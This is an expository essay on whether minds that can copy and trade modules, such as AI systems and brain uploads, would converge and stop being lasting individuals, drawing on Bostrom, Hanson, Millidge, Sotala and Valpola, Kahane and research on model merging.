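# Whether minds that share modules would become alike and stop being lasting individuals

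## Background: minds whose parts can be copied

A modular mind is a hypothetical mind made of separable parts, some of which it can copy from other minds or give to them. Two such minds, A and B, might each have a memory, a planner and a language module. If A has the better planner and B the better memory, then after one exchange both could run A's planner and B's memory, along with whichever language module works better. Someone who used to tell them apart by how they planned and what they remembered would now find that much harder. If thousands of minds traded parts like this for years, they might all end up with the same ones, and it is unclear whether any of them would still be a lasting individual in the way a person is.

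The question covers AI systems and uploads, which are human minds that run as software after a very detailed brain scan. Nobody has made an upload, but users already move pieces between some AI systems in a crude way.

### Why people cannot trade parts of their minds

Human brains have no direct connection to one another, so people share what they know through behaviour, mostly speech and writing. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) points out that language is a slow channel between minds, that it squeezes thought into a small set of discrete symbols, and that everyone has to learn separately how to put thoughts into it and get them out again. A strong chess player can explain an opening to a friend, but she cannot give him whatever in her brain picks out a promising position at a glance, and he will need years to develop his own.

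Some knowledge never passes from one person to another because nobody knows it would be worth explaining. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, give the example of an economist and a physicist. Ideas in their two fields may be linked in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. The two could find the link by teaching each other at length, but they would first have to suspect that doing so would be useful.

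Far more information passes between the parts of a single brain. The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves, has 200 to 250 million fibres by Sotala and Valpola's figures. The brain implant they cite, which let a person control a robotic hand by thought in 2006, had 96 electrodes. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes rapid progress in linking brains directly to one another, so language may not remain the only channel between them. But sending signals between brains is still far from copying a skill from one to another.

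Software can be copied exactly with almost no effort. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion already exchange LoRAs, small add-ons that change how the model draws by adjusting its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* points to a website where people download LoRAs and mix several in one model as a weighted sum, and the mixtures mostly behave as expected. Researchers also combine whole models. They take several copies of one base model, each trained further for a different task, and merge them without more training. The Oxford Mathematical Institute reports that this often works, though it is not always clear when or why a given recipe should succeed. Both examples are weak evidence about minds in general, because the pieces come from a common base and so are more likely to fit together than parts of minds with separate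 histories.

### Terms

A module is a part of a mind that does one job and that someone could in principle remove, copy or replace without rebuilding the rest. The job may be as narrow as arithmetic or as broad as making decisions about one's life. This definition doesn't imply that any actual mind has modules. If a skill is spread across a whole network, for example, there may be no separate part to copy.

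The format in which modules pass information to each other is their interface. A module works in a new mind only if the formats match or something can translate between them. Sotala and Valpola compare a standard interface to a natural language, which takes effort to learn once but then lets strangers talk at their first meeting. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) expected modules that followed a common standard to be more productive, which would push others to adopt it. He also thought there might be several competing standards, with some modules translating between them. Millidge's candidate interface for neural networks is the embedding, the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent a word, an image or an idea.

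Convergence is the process by which different minds come to contain the same modules. It can stop partway. For example, a group of minds might all adopt the same planner but keep their own memories.

How far convergence goes depends partly on selection pressure, which is how strongly competition favours better-performing minds or modules over slightly worse ones. Selection for professional skill is weak among humans today. Sotala and Valpola observe that a top-earning lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three. An upload that earns well, however, could pay for computers to run more copies of itself. In Sotala and Valpola's example, the best worker in a field is 0.1 per cent more effective than the second best and is willing to let employers copy him as often as they like. Every employer might then choose him, which in a large enough profession would lead to a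 multimillionfold difference in the number of copies. This extreme case assumes that employers can measure so small a difference and care about nothing else, but it shows how much stronger selection pressure could be once copying is cheap.

In economics, autarky is the condition of a country that lives without trade. An autarkic mind contains every ability it needs. Human minds are largely autarkic, since each person remembers, plans, talks and decides with only some help from notebooks, calculators and colleagues. Bostrom suggested that minds of the human type may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology. Once modules can be copied and signals can pass quickly between parts of different brains, a different design may be best. He also took seriously the possibility that abilities might still work best in bundles of roughly human size, because a mathematics module may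 have to fit the language module, and both may have to fit the part that makes decisions. Minds would then have less reason to trade.

### Four meanings of "losing individuality"

People who say that sharing modules would cost minds their individuality may have quite different losses in view.

One possible effect is a loss of population variety, meaning that fewer different kinds of mind exist at one time. Sotala and Valpola repeat a speculation by the economist Robin Hanson that copies of a single upload might fill a large share of a profession such as contract law. The profession would then have a handful of kinds of lawyer instead of thousands.

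A mind is distinctive if it differs from other minds at a given time. It can lose its distinctiveness without changing, because other minds have come to resemble it. If A has an unusual way of planning and everybody copies A's planner, A still plans as before, but its planning no longer sets it apart.

A mind persists if it remains the same individual over time. Suppose B replaces its planner in January, its language module in March and its memory in June. In July, the mind called B has none of the parts B had at the start of the year, and it is at least doubtful that this is the same individual.

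Finally, Millidge uses "sovereignty" to mean that a mind has features no other agent can rewrite at will. An AI assistant whose owner can edit its goals lacks sovereignty over those goals, even if the owner never edits them.

These losses are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others. For example, a thousand identical copies of one mind, running side by side, are a thousand separate minds. Switching one off ends something for that mind and leaves the other 999 running. Each may persist for centuries, and each is sovereign if nobody else has access to its workings. But they are all the same kind of mind, and none is distinctive.

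In *Individuality as Difference* (2024), the philosopher Guy Kahane imagines people he calls the Identicals, who have the same personalities, the same pasts and the same thoughts at each moment. To set other worries aside, he stipulates that they are not clones and that no regime forces them to conform; natural causes happen to have made them alike. Each Identical makes informed choices and lives by its own idea of a good life, but they all choose the same things. They have the same moral standing as anyone else: if it is wrong to push an ordinary person in front of a trolley to save five others, it is wrong to push an Identical. The Identicals are separate people with autonomy and full moral status, and they lack only difference from one another.

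Kahane believes that this alone is a misfortune for each of them. It is not a misfortune on the main theories of well-being, since the Identicals can be happy, get what they want, know a great deal and achieve impressive things. His case rests on the reader's sense that something is still wrong with such lives, and on how much many people already care about standing out. He admits he doubts that the value of being distinct can be explained without relying heavily on such intuitions. A reader who finds the Identicals merely odd can reject his verdict and still accept the distinction between being separate and being distinct.

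A population's variety is also different from the distinctiveness of its members. In another of Kahane's examples, one Identical among thousands becomes markedly different from the rest. The population is hardly more varied, but the change for that individual is enormous. Conversely, a world with a million kinds of mind and a million members of each kind would have great variety, but every mind in it would have many doubles.

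A mind can be unique without lasting. If mind B keeps taking rare modules from unusual sources and discarding them a month later, no other mind is ever quite like B, but there may be no lasting B either. Being unusual also doesn't protect a mind from being rewritten. Kahane gives the human parallel of a person whose life is run by a committee of creative geniuses. That life might be thrillingly unique, but the person would have no autonomy.

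The line between distinctiveness and persistence is less firm than the others, because some accounts of personal identity connect the two. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit held that a person continues through links of memory, character and intention. Kahane points out that Parfit wanted the relevant features to distinguish a person from most others in the community. If that is right, a mind that came to share all its traits with everyone else would have lost some of what could make it the same mind next year. But if persistence needs only an unbroken chain of causes, losing distinctiveness would not threaten it.

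Identical copies need not stay identical. Kahane discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which many persons are printed from one prototype. Because they do not share their experiences afterwards, they grow less alike and in time become individual personalities. Minds that kept exchanging memories would not diverge so easily, and this continued exchange distinguishes the modular case from ordinary copying.

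### Where the question came from

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in 2004 against the view that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. One of his two counterexamples was a future in which uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules. He feared that the most successful complexes of modules might not be conscious, which would leave a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters. He did not predict this outcome, and he granted that standard modules might prove almost completely unworkable. The possible loss of consciousness concerned him more than whether minds would become alike.

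Eight years later, Sotala and Valpola focused on identity. They noted that earlier writers had mostly assumed that uploads could be copied but would otherwise stay separate. They considered minds that join, fully or in part, and minds that only copy memories from each other. In the most extreme case, they imagined a society in which minds share almost everything that can be shared and differ only in their core preferences, so that it might no longer make sense to speak of individuals. They said this depends on whether memories and skills can move between minds without bringing preferences along, which they could not answer.

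Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that people who gave up their individuality to form a hivemind might flourish, and that the usual horror at the idea is mistaken.

Millidge's July 2023 post, *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, moved the subject from uploads to the kind of neural networks that companies were already building. He expected AI systems to pass code and weights to one another, much as bacteria pass genes, and people to join in once brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which link a brain to a machine, allowed it. He thought competition would split AI systems into a great many specialised types, each fitted to its own economic niche, rather than make them uniform.

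Millidge returned to modular minds in two 2026 essays. In the July essay, he asks what happens to autarkic minds when thinking can be outsourced. He sets aside the problem of sameness by assuming that minds stay somewhat distinct and have not decayed into one uniform "optimal mind". In the September essay, he asks whether that assumption holds, and what individuality would mean if competition were strong enough to determine every feature of a mind. He also considers whether such minds would become parts of a larger one, a supermind. He labels all three pieces speculative, the September essay most emphatically.

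## The argument that sharing modules makes minds alike

The argument that modular minds would lose their individuality has five premises. The first four imply that minds will share the same modules, and the fifth connects those modules with individuality.

1. Minds consist of separable modules.
2. A module from one mind works in another at low cost.
3. For each function, one module is best, whatever the rest of the mind is like and whatever modules other minds use.
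4. Minds that do not adopt the best module lose out to minds that do, or they choose to adopt it.

So minds come to share the same modules.

5. A mind's individuality lies in its modules.

So minds lose their individuality.

No single source states the argument in exactly this form. Bostrom described uploads that buy mental functions because competition rewards it. Sotala and Valpola raised the possibility that heavy sharing would leave no separate individuals, and Millidge modeled how selection removes variety.

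### How the premises fit together

The claim that minds consist of separable modules is about future minds, so it could be true even if human brains do not divide neatly into modules. According to *Decomposing Agency*, people who picture a future AI as a very clever human tend to assume that it will be practically indivisible, as a person is. Developers could build indivisible agents, but they could also build agents out of separate parts.

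Modules would hardly spread between minds if each one took years to fit. If adapting mind A's planner to mind B takes as much work as training a new planner, B may as well train its own. That work includes any training the planner needs before it can communicate with the other modules in B, which Bostrom thought might be necessary.

The premise that each function has one best module combines two claims. The first is that the best choice doesn't depend on the rest of the mind. This would be false if, for example, a cautious planner suited a mind with a wild imagination and a bold planner suited a mind with a dull one. A and B could then have access to every planner and rightly choose different ones. The second claim is that the best choice doesn't depend on what others use. But a trading strategy may make money only while few traders follow it. Exceptions to both claims are easy to think of,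 so this premise needs more support than the others.

Minds could adopt the best module in two ways. A mind that keeps a slower planner may lose its customers, run out of money for computers and stop running. Or a mind may simply prefer the better planner. Most drivers gave up paper maps for satellite navigation, though few would have lost their jobs by keeping them. Minds could therefore become alike even in a rich and peaceful society. But where survival isn't at stake, a mind that is attached to its own way of planning can refuse the new planner.

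Someone might accept that all minds will have the same modules but deny that individuality disappears, perhaps because minds with the same parts can have had different experiences. The argument leads more directly to a loss of population variety and distinctiveness than to a loss of persistence or sovereignty.

The argument also assumes that many minds exist and compete. In a talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge contrasts this with a scenario where a single AI improves itself until it controls everything. He calls the world of many AIs "AI polytheism" and imagines perhaps trillions of them competing economically or militarily. He thinks people understand this world much less well than one with a single dominant AI.

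### Millidge's model of selection

Millidge's model shows how competition could remove variety. In it, a mind is a policy, a rule that determines what the mind does in each situation. Two copies of one policy may act differently because they have had different experiences, but he counts them as the same agent in the model. He admits that this may not be the best view of individuality.

Each policy π has a score, S(π), for how well it does in competition. After selection, the share of the population with policy π is

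p(π) = exp(βS(π)) / Z

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, β is the selection pressure, and Z is the sum of exp(βS) over all policies. Dividing by Z makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose there are three policies, with scores of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80.

| Score | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 10 | Share at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 33% | 57% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 35% | under 1% |
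| 0.80 | 33% | 8% | almost 0% |

With no selection pressure, the scores don't affect how common each policy is. At β = 10, the best policy is the most common, but more than 40% of the population still has one of the others. At β = 100, almost the whole population has the best policy.

The ratio of two policies' shares is exp(β × the gap between their scores). At β = 100, the better policy's share is about 148 times the other's if the gap is 0.05, but only 1.1 times if the gap is 0.001. Strong pressure can therefore remove clearly worse policies and leave many that are almost as good as the best.

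Selection does not eliminate policies that tie for best, however strong it is. If a fourth policy also scores 1.00, it has the same share as the first at every value of β. At β = 100, each has almost 50 per cent of the population, and as β grows without limit, each approaches half. In a small population, chance could still eliminate one of them, as surnames die out in a small village.

The same formula describes populations growing at different rates. Suppose all policies start out equally common, and the copies of each multiply at a rate proportional to its score. After time t, their shares are proportional to exp(kSt), where k is a constant, so kt takes the place of β. Even weak selection then removes everything but the best if it continues for long enough and no new policies appear. For software minds, this might take only a short time, since Bostrom thought a population of uploads could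 double in days or less.

If one policy is best and selection is extremely strong, anyone who knew the environment and the scoring rule could work out what every mind was like without examining any. Millidge takes this as a first sign that such minds would not be individuals in any meaningful sense. But his formula gives each policy a fixed score, whatever the rest of the population is doing. It therefore assumes part of the third premise and cannot be evidence for it. Millidge later considers scores that change with the population.

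### What sharing adds to ordinary competition

Better minds would tend to replace worse ones even if minds could not share anything. Sharing matters because it lets modules compete separately.

Suppose mind A scores 9 for planning and 4 for memory, a total of 13, while mind B scores 5 for planning and 6 for memory, a total of 11. If customers have to choose between whole minds, A wins. B disappears along with its better memory, while A's weaker memory survives because it comes with an excellent planner. If A and B can copy from each other, both can have A's planner and B's memory, for a total of 15. Nobody then uses the two weaker modules, so sharing can make a population uniform without any mind dying.

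A slightly weak module is also more likely to survive inside a large mind than on its own. Suppose two minds have ten modules each, and each mind's score is the average of its modules' scores. Nine of the modules are equally good in both minds, but the tenth scores 1.00 in one and 0.95 in the other, so the minds' scores differ by only 0.005. At β = 100, Millidge's formula gives the mind with the weaker module 38 per cent of the population. If the two modules compete directly at the same β, the weaker one gets less than 1 per cent. In practice, though, the pressure on single modules might be weaker than this, because it is often easier to see that a mind works well than to see which of its modules is responsible.

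If a mind has ten slots for modules and each slot has five possible variants, there are 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, possible minds. If one variant is best in each slot regardless of what fills the other slots, copying module by module can reduce this variety to a single kind of mind.

Competition between whole minds could have the same result, but only if one of them had all ten of the best variants. Among twenty minds with randomly selected modules, the chance that at least one has the full set is about one in 490,000, but the chance that each of the ten best variants exists somewhere among them is about 89 per cent. The winner of a competition between whole minds will therefore almost certainly have some mediocre parts, while minds that can share modules can probably put together the best mind possible.

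Sharing modules doesn't reduce variety by itself, and could increase it at first. Two minds that differ in all ten slots can produce 1,024 combinations, all but two of them new. Bostrom also pointed out that recombined modules might have unexpected effects. Variety falls later if minds keep choosing the same variants, which they have reason to do only if those variants are best for all of them.

A few exceptions would leave much variety. If minds could not or would not share the modules in three of the ten slots, and all five variants survived in each of those slots, there would still be 125 kinds of mind. If two variants tied for best in every slot, 1,024 kinds could survive however strong the selection pressure.

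### Copying whole minds

Copying can reduce variety even if nobody can take a mind apart. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, also called "ems" or uploads. Millidge's talk mentions the book as one of the few earlier works on a world of many competing AIs.

Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when the first ems arrive. Engineers will be able to copy an em and make a limited set of small changes, but not usefully rearrange its mind. Ems therefore spread as whole minds. An employer can train one em for a job and then make a million copies, each with the original's memories, skills and personality. Hanson discusses merging minds only briefly, as a variation on his main scenario.

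All the copies of one human make up a "clan". In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson says that strong competition would make most ems copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs. In his summary of a later chapter, he says that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, puts the number of people who would be uploaded at all at a few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand. But Hanson expects the leading clans to discriminate against less common ones, so some ems would come from outside the top thousand. He imagines many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, so an average leading clan would have at least millions of copies.

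Competition for work causes this concentration. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks are available. Most ems could then barely afford to exist, even if they worked for half or more of their waking hours. A clan noticeably less productive than its rivals would struggle to pay for its computers.

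A thousand originals might also resemble one another. The reviewer at Econlib (2016) asks why employers who can pick so few people out of all humanity would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. Hanson also describes ems as workaholics, with abilities on the level of Olympic medallists or heads of state. He expects them to be unusually conscientious, agreeable and religious, because he thinks such people are more productive. On either view, selection would make the clans similar in the traits that affect their work.

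Traits that employers aren't looking for would have a better chance of surviving if employers had to copy whole minds. An employer who copies an excellent lawyer also gets her childhood memories and her taste in music. Hanson expects almost all ems to stay near the range of human variation and to have friends, lovers and moods. He thinks the brain's complex design makes it unlikely that ems would completely lose any major human capacity, though they might become less inclined towards art, sex or parenthood. If employers could copy the lawyer's legal skill separately, they would have no commercial reason to copy her taste in music.

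Ems would also have some individuality within their clans. Hanson expects whole teams to be copied together, and each new team to develop its own culture quickly. Because its clan is secure, an em would put more effort into being a particular member of a particular team. Hanson leaves open whether copies that grow apart stop being the same person gradually or at a definite point. If the thousand clans could also trade modules, and the argument's premises were all true, even the differences between the original thousand people might disappear.

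### Bostrom's outsourcing uploads

Twelve years before Hanson's book, Bostrom imagined a future in which uploads do trade modules, a scenario he called "The Mindless Outsourcers". In it, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Meanwhile, neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate single modules and connect them to modules from other minds.

The uploads then begin to buy functions from others. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent time from a firm that does only arithmetic. If it is bad with words, it can hire a professional language module to express its thoughts. It can also let a certified "executive module" scan its goals, manage its assets and make decisions about its personal life. Each purchase makes sense to the upload because it gets better results than it could produce itself at the same cost, but together the purchases may leave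 it with almost nothing to do.

Bostrom compared uploads that would rather do their own thinking with people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. Such hobbies are safe in a rich society, but he expected freely copying uploads to be poor. An upload can make an adult copy of itself almost instantly, so the number of uploads could grow much faster than the economy, until average income fell close to the minimum needed to survive. An upload that paid extra to do its own arithmetic could then afford fewer copies than one that rented the module. In Millidge's terms, rapid copying gives uploads very little slack.

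How much an upload would outsource also depends on the cost of dealing with suppliers. Bostrom refers to the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 paper on the nature of the firm. Coase argued that firms do some work themselves because finding suppliers and agreeing terms with them is costly. Similarly, an upload might keep its own language module if sending thoughts to an outside module and checking the results cost more than it saved.

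#### What might disappear

Bostrom supported his fear of a world without conscious beings by pointing to how people today treat things larger and smaller than minds. Hardly anyone thinks a corporation has feelings beyond those of its members, and people will close one down without regret if it no longer benefits anyone. People also don't think a neurosurgeon wrongs a piece of brain by removing it to help the patient. Single modules and vast colonies of modules might have no feelings either. Bostrom saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, so he did not object to machines as such.

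He described a second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which the workers are still conscious but have little to live for. Humour, love, games and art may have helped human ancestors survive and reproduce but may be no use to an upload. The most successful uploads might do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

One reason for hope is that apparently useless behaviour can be a signal. A peacock's tail is a burden, so only a fit bird can sustain a splendid one. Perhaps uploads would go on joking and making music to show how capable they were. Bostrom doubted that signalling would preserve much of this behaviour. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would not need mates to reproduce. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities with less effort than the mind would need to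 show them off. And some displays are wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying property in public. Direct inspection would also make it easier to find out which module was best, so modular minds could converge more quickly.

Bostrom also distinguished two ways a kind of mind might be outcompeted. It might run out of resources and die out, or it might survive without falling in number while its share of the population shrank. Millidge's formula gives only each kind's share of the population, not its numbers. One per cent of a trillion minds is still ten billion, more than the number of humans alive today. Bostrom would not have been reassured, because the other 99 per cent would be taking up resources that conscious minds could have used better.

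#### Taxing outsourcing

Bostrom thought attempts to prevent ruthless competitors from arising would fail. Careful checks could stop errors when a mind is copied, but new combinations of modules and ordinary learning could still change what minds want. Some people alive today would gladly outsource most of their functions if they were uploads and doing so helped them multiply.

He therefore proposed to change what competition rewards by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that stay conscious and keep interests beyond work. He called these minds eudaemonic, from the Greek for flourishing. He preferred this to a ban on outsourcing, which would be crude and lose a great deal of useful production. Uploads would still outsource the tasks where it brought the greatest benefit, but the eudaemonic minds would still thrive.

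Millidge's formula shows what such a tax might do. Suppose an upload that outsources everything scores 1.00 and a eudaemonic one scores 0.95. At β = 100, the outsourcers outnumber the others by about 148 to 1. A tax that lowers the outsourcers' score by 0.05 makes the two kinds equally common, and a tax of 0.10 reverses the original ratio. Under strong selection, a modest error in setting the tax could nearly eliminate one side. But Bostrom wanted only to keep some niche in which eudaemonic minds did best, which doesn't require the two kinds to be evenly matched everywhere, and he was happy for other kinds to do useful work elsewhere.

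The policy might not keep minds different from one another. A trillion copies of a single contented upload could all qualify for the subsidy. That population would avoid the outcome Bostrom feared most, but it would have no variety.

People who wanted eudaemonic minds to survive could try to pay for them privately rather than through a tax. Bostrom gave three reasons why this might not be enough. More efficient minds might become powerful enough to steal from the others or to influence the law in their own favour. Some eudaemonic minds, or their descendants, might come to want other things. And even if millions of people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each could leave the expense to everyone else.

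He also suggested a safeguard for single minds. Before installing a new capacity, an upload could copy itself and give the copy authority to reverse the change within a certain period if the copy judged that it had altered the upload's basic preferences for the worse. This might protect an upload from changes it would have rejected beforehand, but minds that took the risk would still have a competitive advantage.

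Bostrom thought the tax would last only if the world had a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A country that taxed outsourcing on its own would become less productive than its rivals and eventually lose influence or have to abandon the tax. If it foresaw this, it might abandon the tax early. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Millidge similarly argues that the only way to protect human values from competition is to eliminate variation, selection or differences in reproduction, which would require large-scale control over society. He suggests that a powerful AI with the right values or a group of humans enhanced by AI might exercise that control.

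Bostrom's singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a stable alliance of powers, a superintelligent machine or a shared moral code with effective means of enforcement. It could leave its members largely alone and allow them to experiment. But it could also be a dictatorship, and Bostrom acknowledged that creating one might increase the risk of permanent global oppression.

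## Whether a part of one mind can work in another

For mind B to use mind A's planner, the planner must separate cleanly from the rest of A, and B must be able to work with it without needing a lot of time and resources to adjust. The second condition could fail even if the first holds, just as a recipient's immune system may attack a heart that was removed intact. The argument's first two premises claim that both conditions will hold.

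### Systems that come in parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect complicated things to have parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches are equally complex. Tempus assembles each watch piece by piece, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora first builds groups of ten parts that hold together on their own, and then joins the groups. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Hora completes nine out of ten groups, while Tempus completes 44 watches in every million attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. He thought the lesson, though not the figure, applied to evolution, where the complex things that have had time to appear are those made of stable parts.

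Training a neural network adjusts all the weights a little at a time, and an interruption doesn't destroy the work already done, as it can when someone is building a watch. A trained mind could therefore be very complex without having first existed as separate, finished parts.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, those within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

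Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every hour and differences between rooms halve every day. After eight hours, less than half a per cent of the differences within rooms is left, compared with 79 per cent of those between rooms.

Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods depends only on their overall behavior. For example, a room's temperature depends on how warm the room next door is overall, but hardly on which cubicle there was warmest at first.

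If a mind's planner needed only brief summaries from its memory, an engineer could replace that memory with any other that supplied the same kind of summary. But even weak influences between parts add up over time. A planner that has spent years with an unreliable memory may have developed a habit of checking everything twice, which would only slow down a mind with an excellent memory.

People may also overestimate how common such systems are. Simon warned, in a passage quoted in online notes on his article, that complex systems without this layered structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Researchers who look for parts in a mind may find them partly because they cannot understand other kinds of structure.

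### Brain regions with several jobs

Neuroscientists disagree about how far human abilities are located in separate parts of the brain. Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, describes a group of theories according to which circuits that first served one purpose commonly take on others, during evolution or normal individual development, often without losing the original one. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in speech but is also active in various tasks that involve movement.

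Pasqualotto (2016), in *Multisensory integration substantiates distributed and overlapping neural networks*, considers three decades of research on the senses decisive support for reuse. Some brain areas process information from more than one sense, and he cites recent evidence that even the primary visual cortex does.

*Network Modularity as a Foundation for Neural Reuse* (2022) argues that the evidence Anderson and others cite is too weak to support the main principles of neural reuse, and proposes to repair the theory with methods from network neuroscience. Researchers in that field describe the brain as a network and look for groups of regions that have many links to each other and few to other regions. *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse* (Stanley and De Brigard, 2016) questions whether reuse conflicts with modularity. A region can belong to one of these groups and still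 take part in many tasks.

This dispute is partly about what "modular" means. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if its subsystems are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other, which is close to Simon's idea. Brains may well be modular in that sense, but trading modules also requires that each one does a single job and that someone can remove it. Copying Broca's area would copy parts of several skills and perhaps no complete skill. If speech depends on many regions working together, an engineer would have to write that pattern of cooperation into regions of the receiving brain that already do other things.

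It is reasonable to expect separable modules in minds that people design to exchange modules, but much less so in scanned human brains. Salatiello reviews simulations in which networks become modular although nobody designed them that way. This can happen when the environment keeps changing but the same sub-tasks recur, or when the simulation penalizes connections. Engineers also have reason to want separate parts, since they can then replace one part with a better version or reuse it in another system.

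### Joining two brains through a translator

Sotala and Valpola describe a way of joining minds that does not require removable parts. They start from patients whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut. In their account, such a patient has two separate minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. They expect that linking two people's brains with millions of artificial fibres would do the reverse, creating a single mind with one focus of attention and access to what both brains know. Cutting the link might produce two minds again, neither with access to the other's knowledge.

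They prefer a route that uses an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works like an extra piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer. It would go roughly like this:

1. Surgeons connect an exocortex to a person's brain. At first, neither can make use of the other's signals.
2. The brain and the exocortex learn through experience what each other's signals mean.
3. Memories and other functions gradually spread into the exocortex, much as the brain already moves long-term memories from the hippocampus to the cortex.
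4. The exocortex learns a standard format for exchanging signals with other exocortices.
5. Two people connect their exocortices and exchange sensations, images and abstract ideas without putting them into words.

The learning depends on what neuroscientists call biased competition. Each area of the cortex has a main source of input, such as the eyes. When that input fits several interpretations, signals from other areas help determine which one prevails. Someone who sees a blurry shape and hears barking will probably see a dog rather than a bush, because signals from the areas that process sound favor the dog. Different areas therefore tend to represent the same object at the same time. An exocortex with enough connections could take part in this process, but it and the brain would first have to learn which signals go with which objects. Sotala and Valpola expect that to take at least days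 and more likely months or years.

Some evidence suggests that the cortex can adapt to strange inputs. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the area that normally processes sound, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive visual information through a display on the tongue feel a tickle at first, but later have something like the experience of seeing. Mice normally have two kinds of colour receptor, and mice born with a gene for a third kind learn to use the extra receptor.

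These experiments show that brain tissue can learn to use new signals, but none of the subjects received a finished skill. The ferrets' rerouted area had to learn to process images from scratch. Adult brains are also less flexible than young children's. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that an adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision does not recover the ability, though a young child probably would.

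A standard format would greatly reduce the amount of learning. If every pair among 1,000 minds had to work out its own translation, they would have to learn 499,500 translations. With a standard, each mind would learn one, for a total of 1,000.

Connecting uploads would not require surgery, and if two of them ran on the same computer, connecting a neuron in one brain to a neuron in the other might be no different from connecting two neurons within a single brain. Engineers would still have to work out which neurons to connect, but they could try many arrangements on copies and delete the copies in which the connections failed. Sotala and Valpola cite Carl Shulman's suggestion that some uploads might agree to this if they regarded deleting a copy as no worse than brief amnesia.

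Sotala and Valpola imagine someone deliberately making a flawed mind so that an enemy group will absorb it, along with its false information or hostile goals. The same trick would work with a module. A careful mind would have to inspect anything it took from a stranger, which could take a lot of work even where the technology makes sharing modules easy.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

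In late 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected many AIs to improve together by trading knowledge and skills, so part of the debate was about whether AIs with different designs could share mental content at all.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, pointed out that AIs were not sharing modules at the time. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug in. To explain why, he imagined two AIs seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on that concept, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if both AIs run the same source code. They could match one concept by looking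 at the same apple and begin to build a common language, but this would take work, and far more if their designs differed. It would usually be easier to hand over the raw data and let the other AI learn for itself, especially as computing became cheaper.

Yudkowsky allowed for some exceptions. Developers might design a family of similar AIs to trade with each other, very sophisticated minds might exchange abstract insights, and a superintelligence would probably solve the translation problem eventually. He was much more pessimistic about uploads because he saw the brain as undocumented "spaghetti code" that nobody had designed for upgrades. He thought even an improvement that AIs could easily share would be very hard to install in an upload.

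Hanson replied three days later in *Shared AI Wins* (2008). He wrote that new technologies usually appear in many forms and then settle on a few standards, while people who stay with unusual designs end up on the margins. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they were more interested in writing papers than in making real systems, and that commercial developers would try harder to achieve it. He also believed that an intelligent mind needs an enormous amount of content as well as a good design, so a loner who started from nothing would lose to a group whose members could build on each other's improvements.

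Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Most large language models now use versions of one design, the transformer, and many developers download trained weights and build on them, as Hanson's view would suggest. But companies still usually train new large models on vast amounts of data instead of assembling them from parts of rivals' models, roughly as Yudkowsky expected. Much of that data is text people wrote, so it carries some of the human heritage Hanson thought AI would have to inherit.

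### Merging trained networks

Researchers can now test how well parts of different networks fit together. The easiest case is to merge further-trained copies of one base model. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of each trained copy. The difference is the change that the training made. They then added the changes for several tasks to the base model:

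merged weights = base weights + λ × (change for task A + change for task B)

λ scales the changes up or down, and researchers find a good value for it by trying several. The table shows what can happen to three weights when λ is 1.

| Base weight | Change for A | Change for B | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

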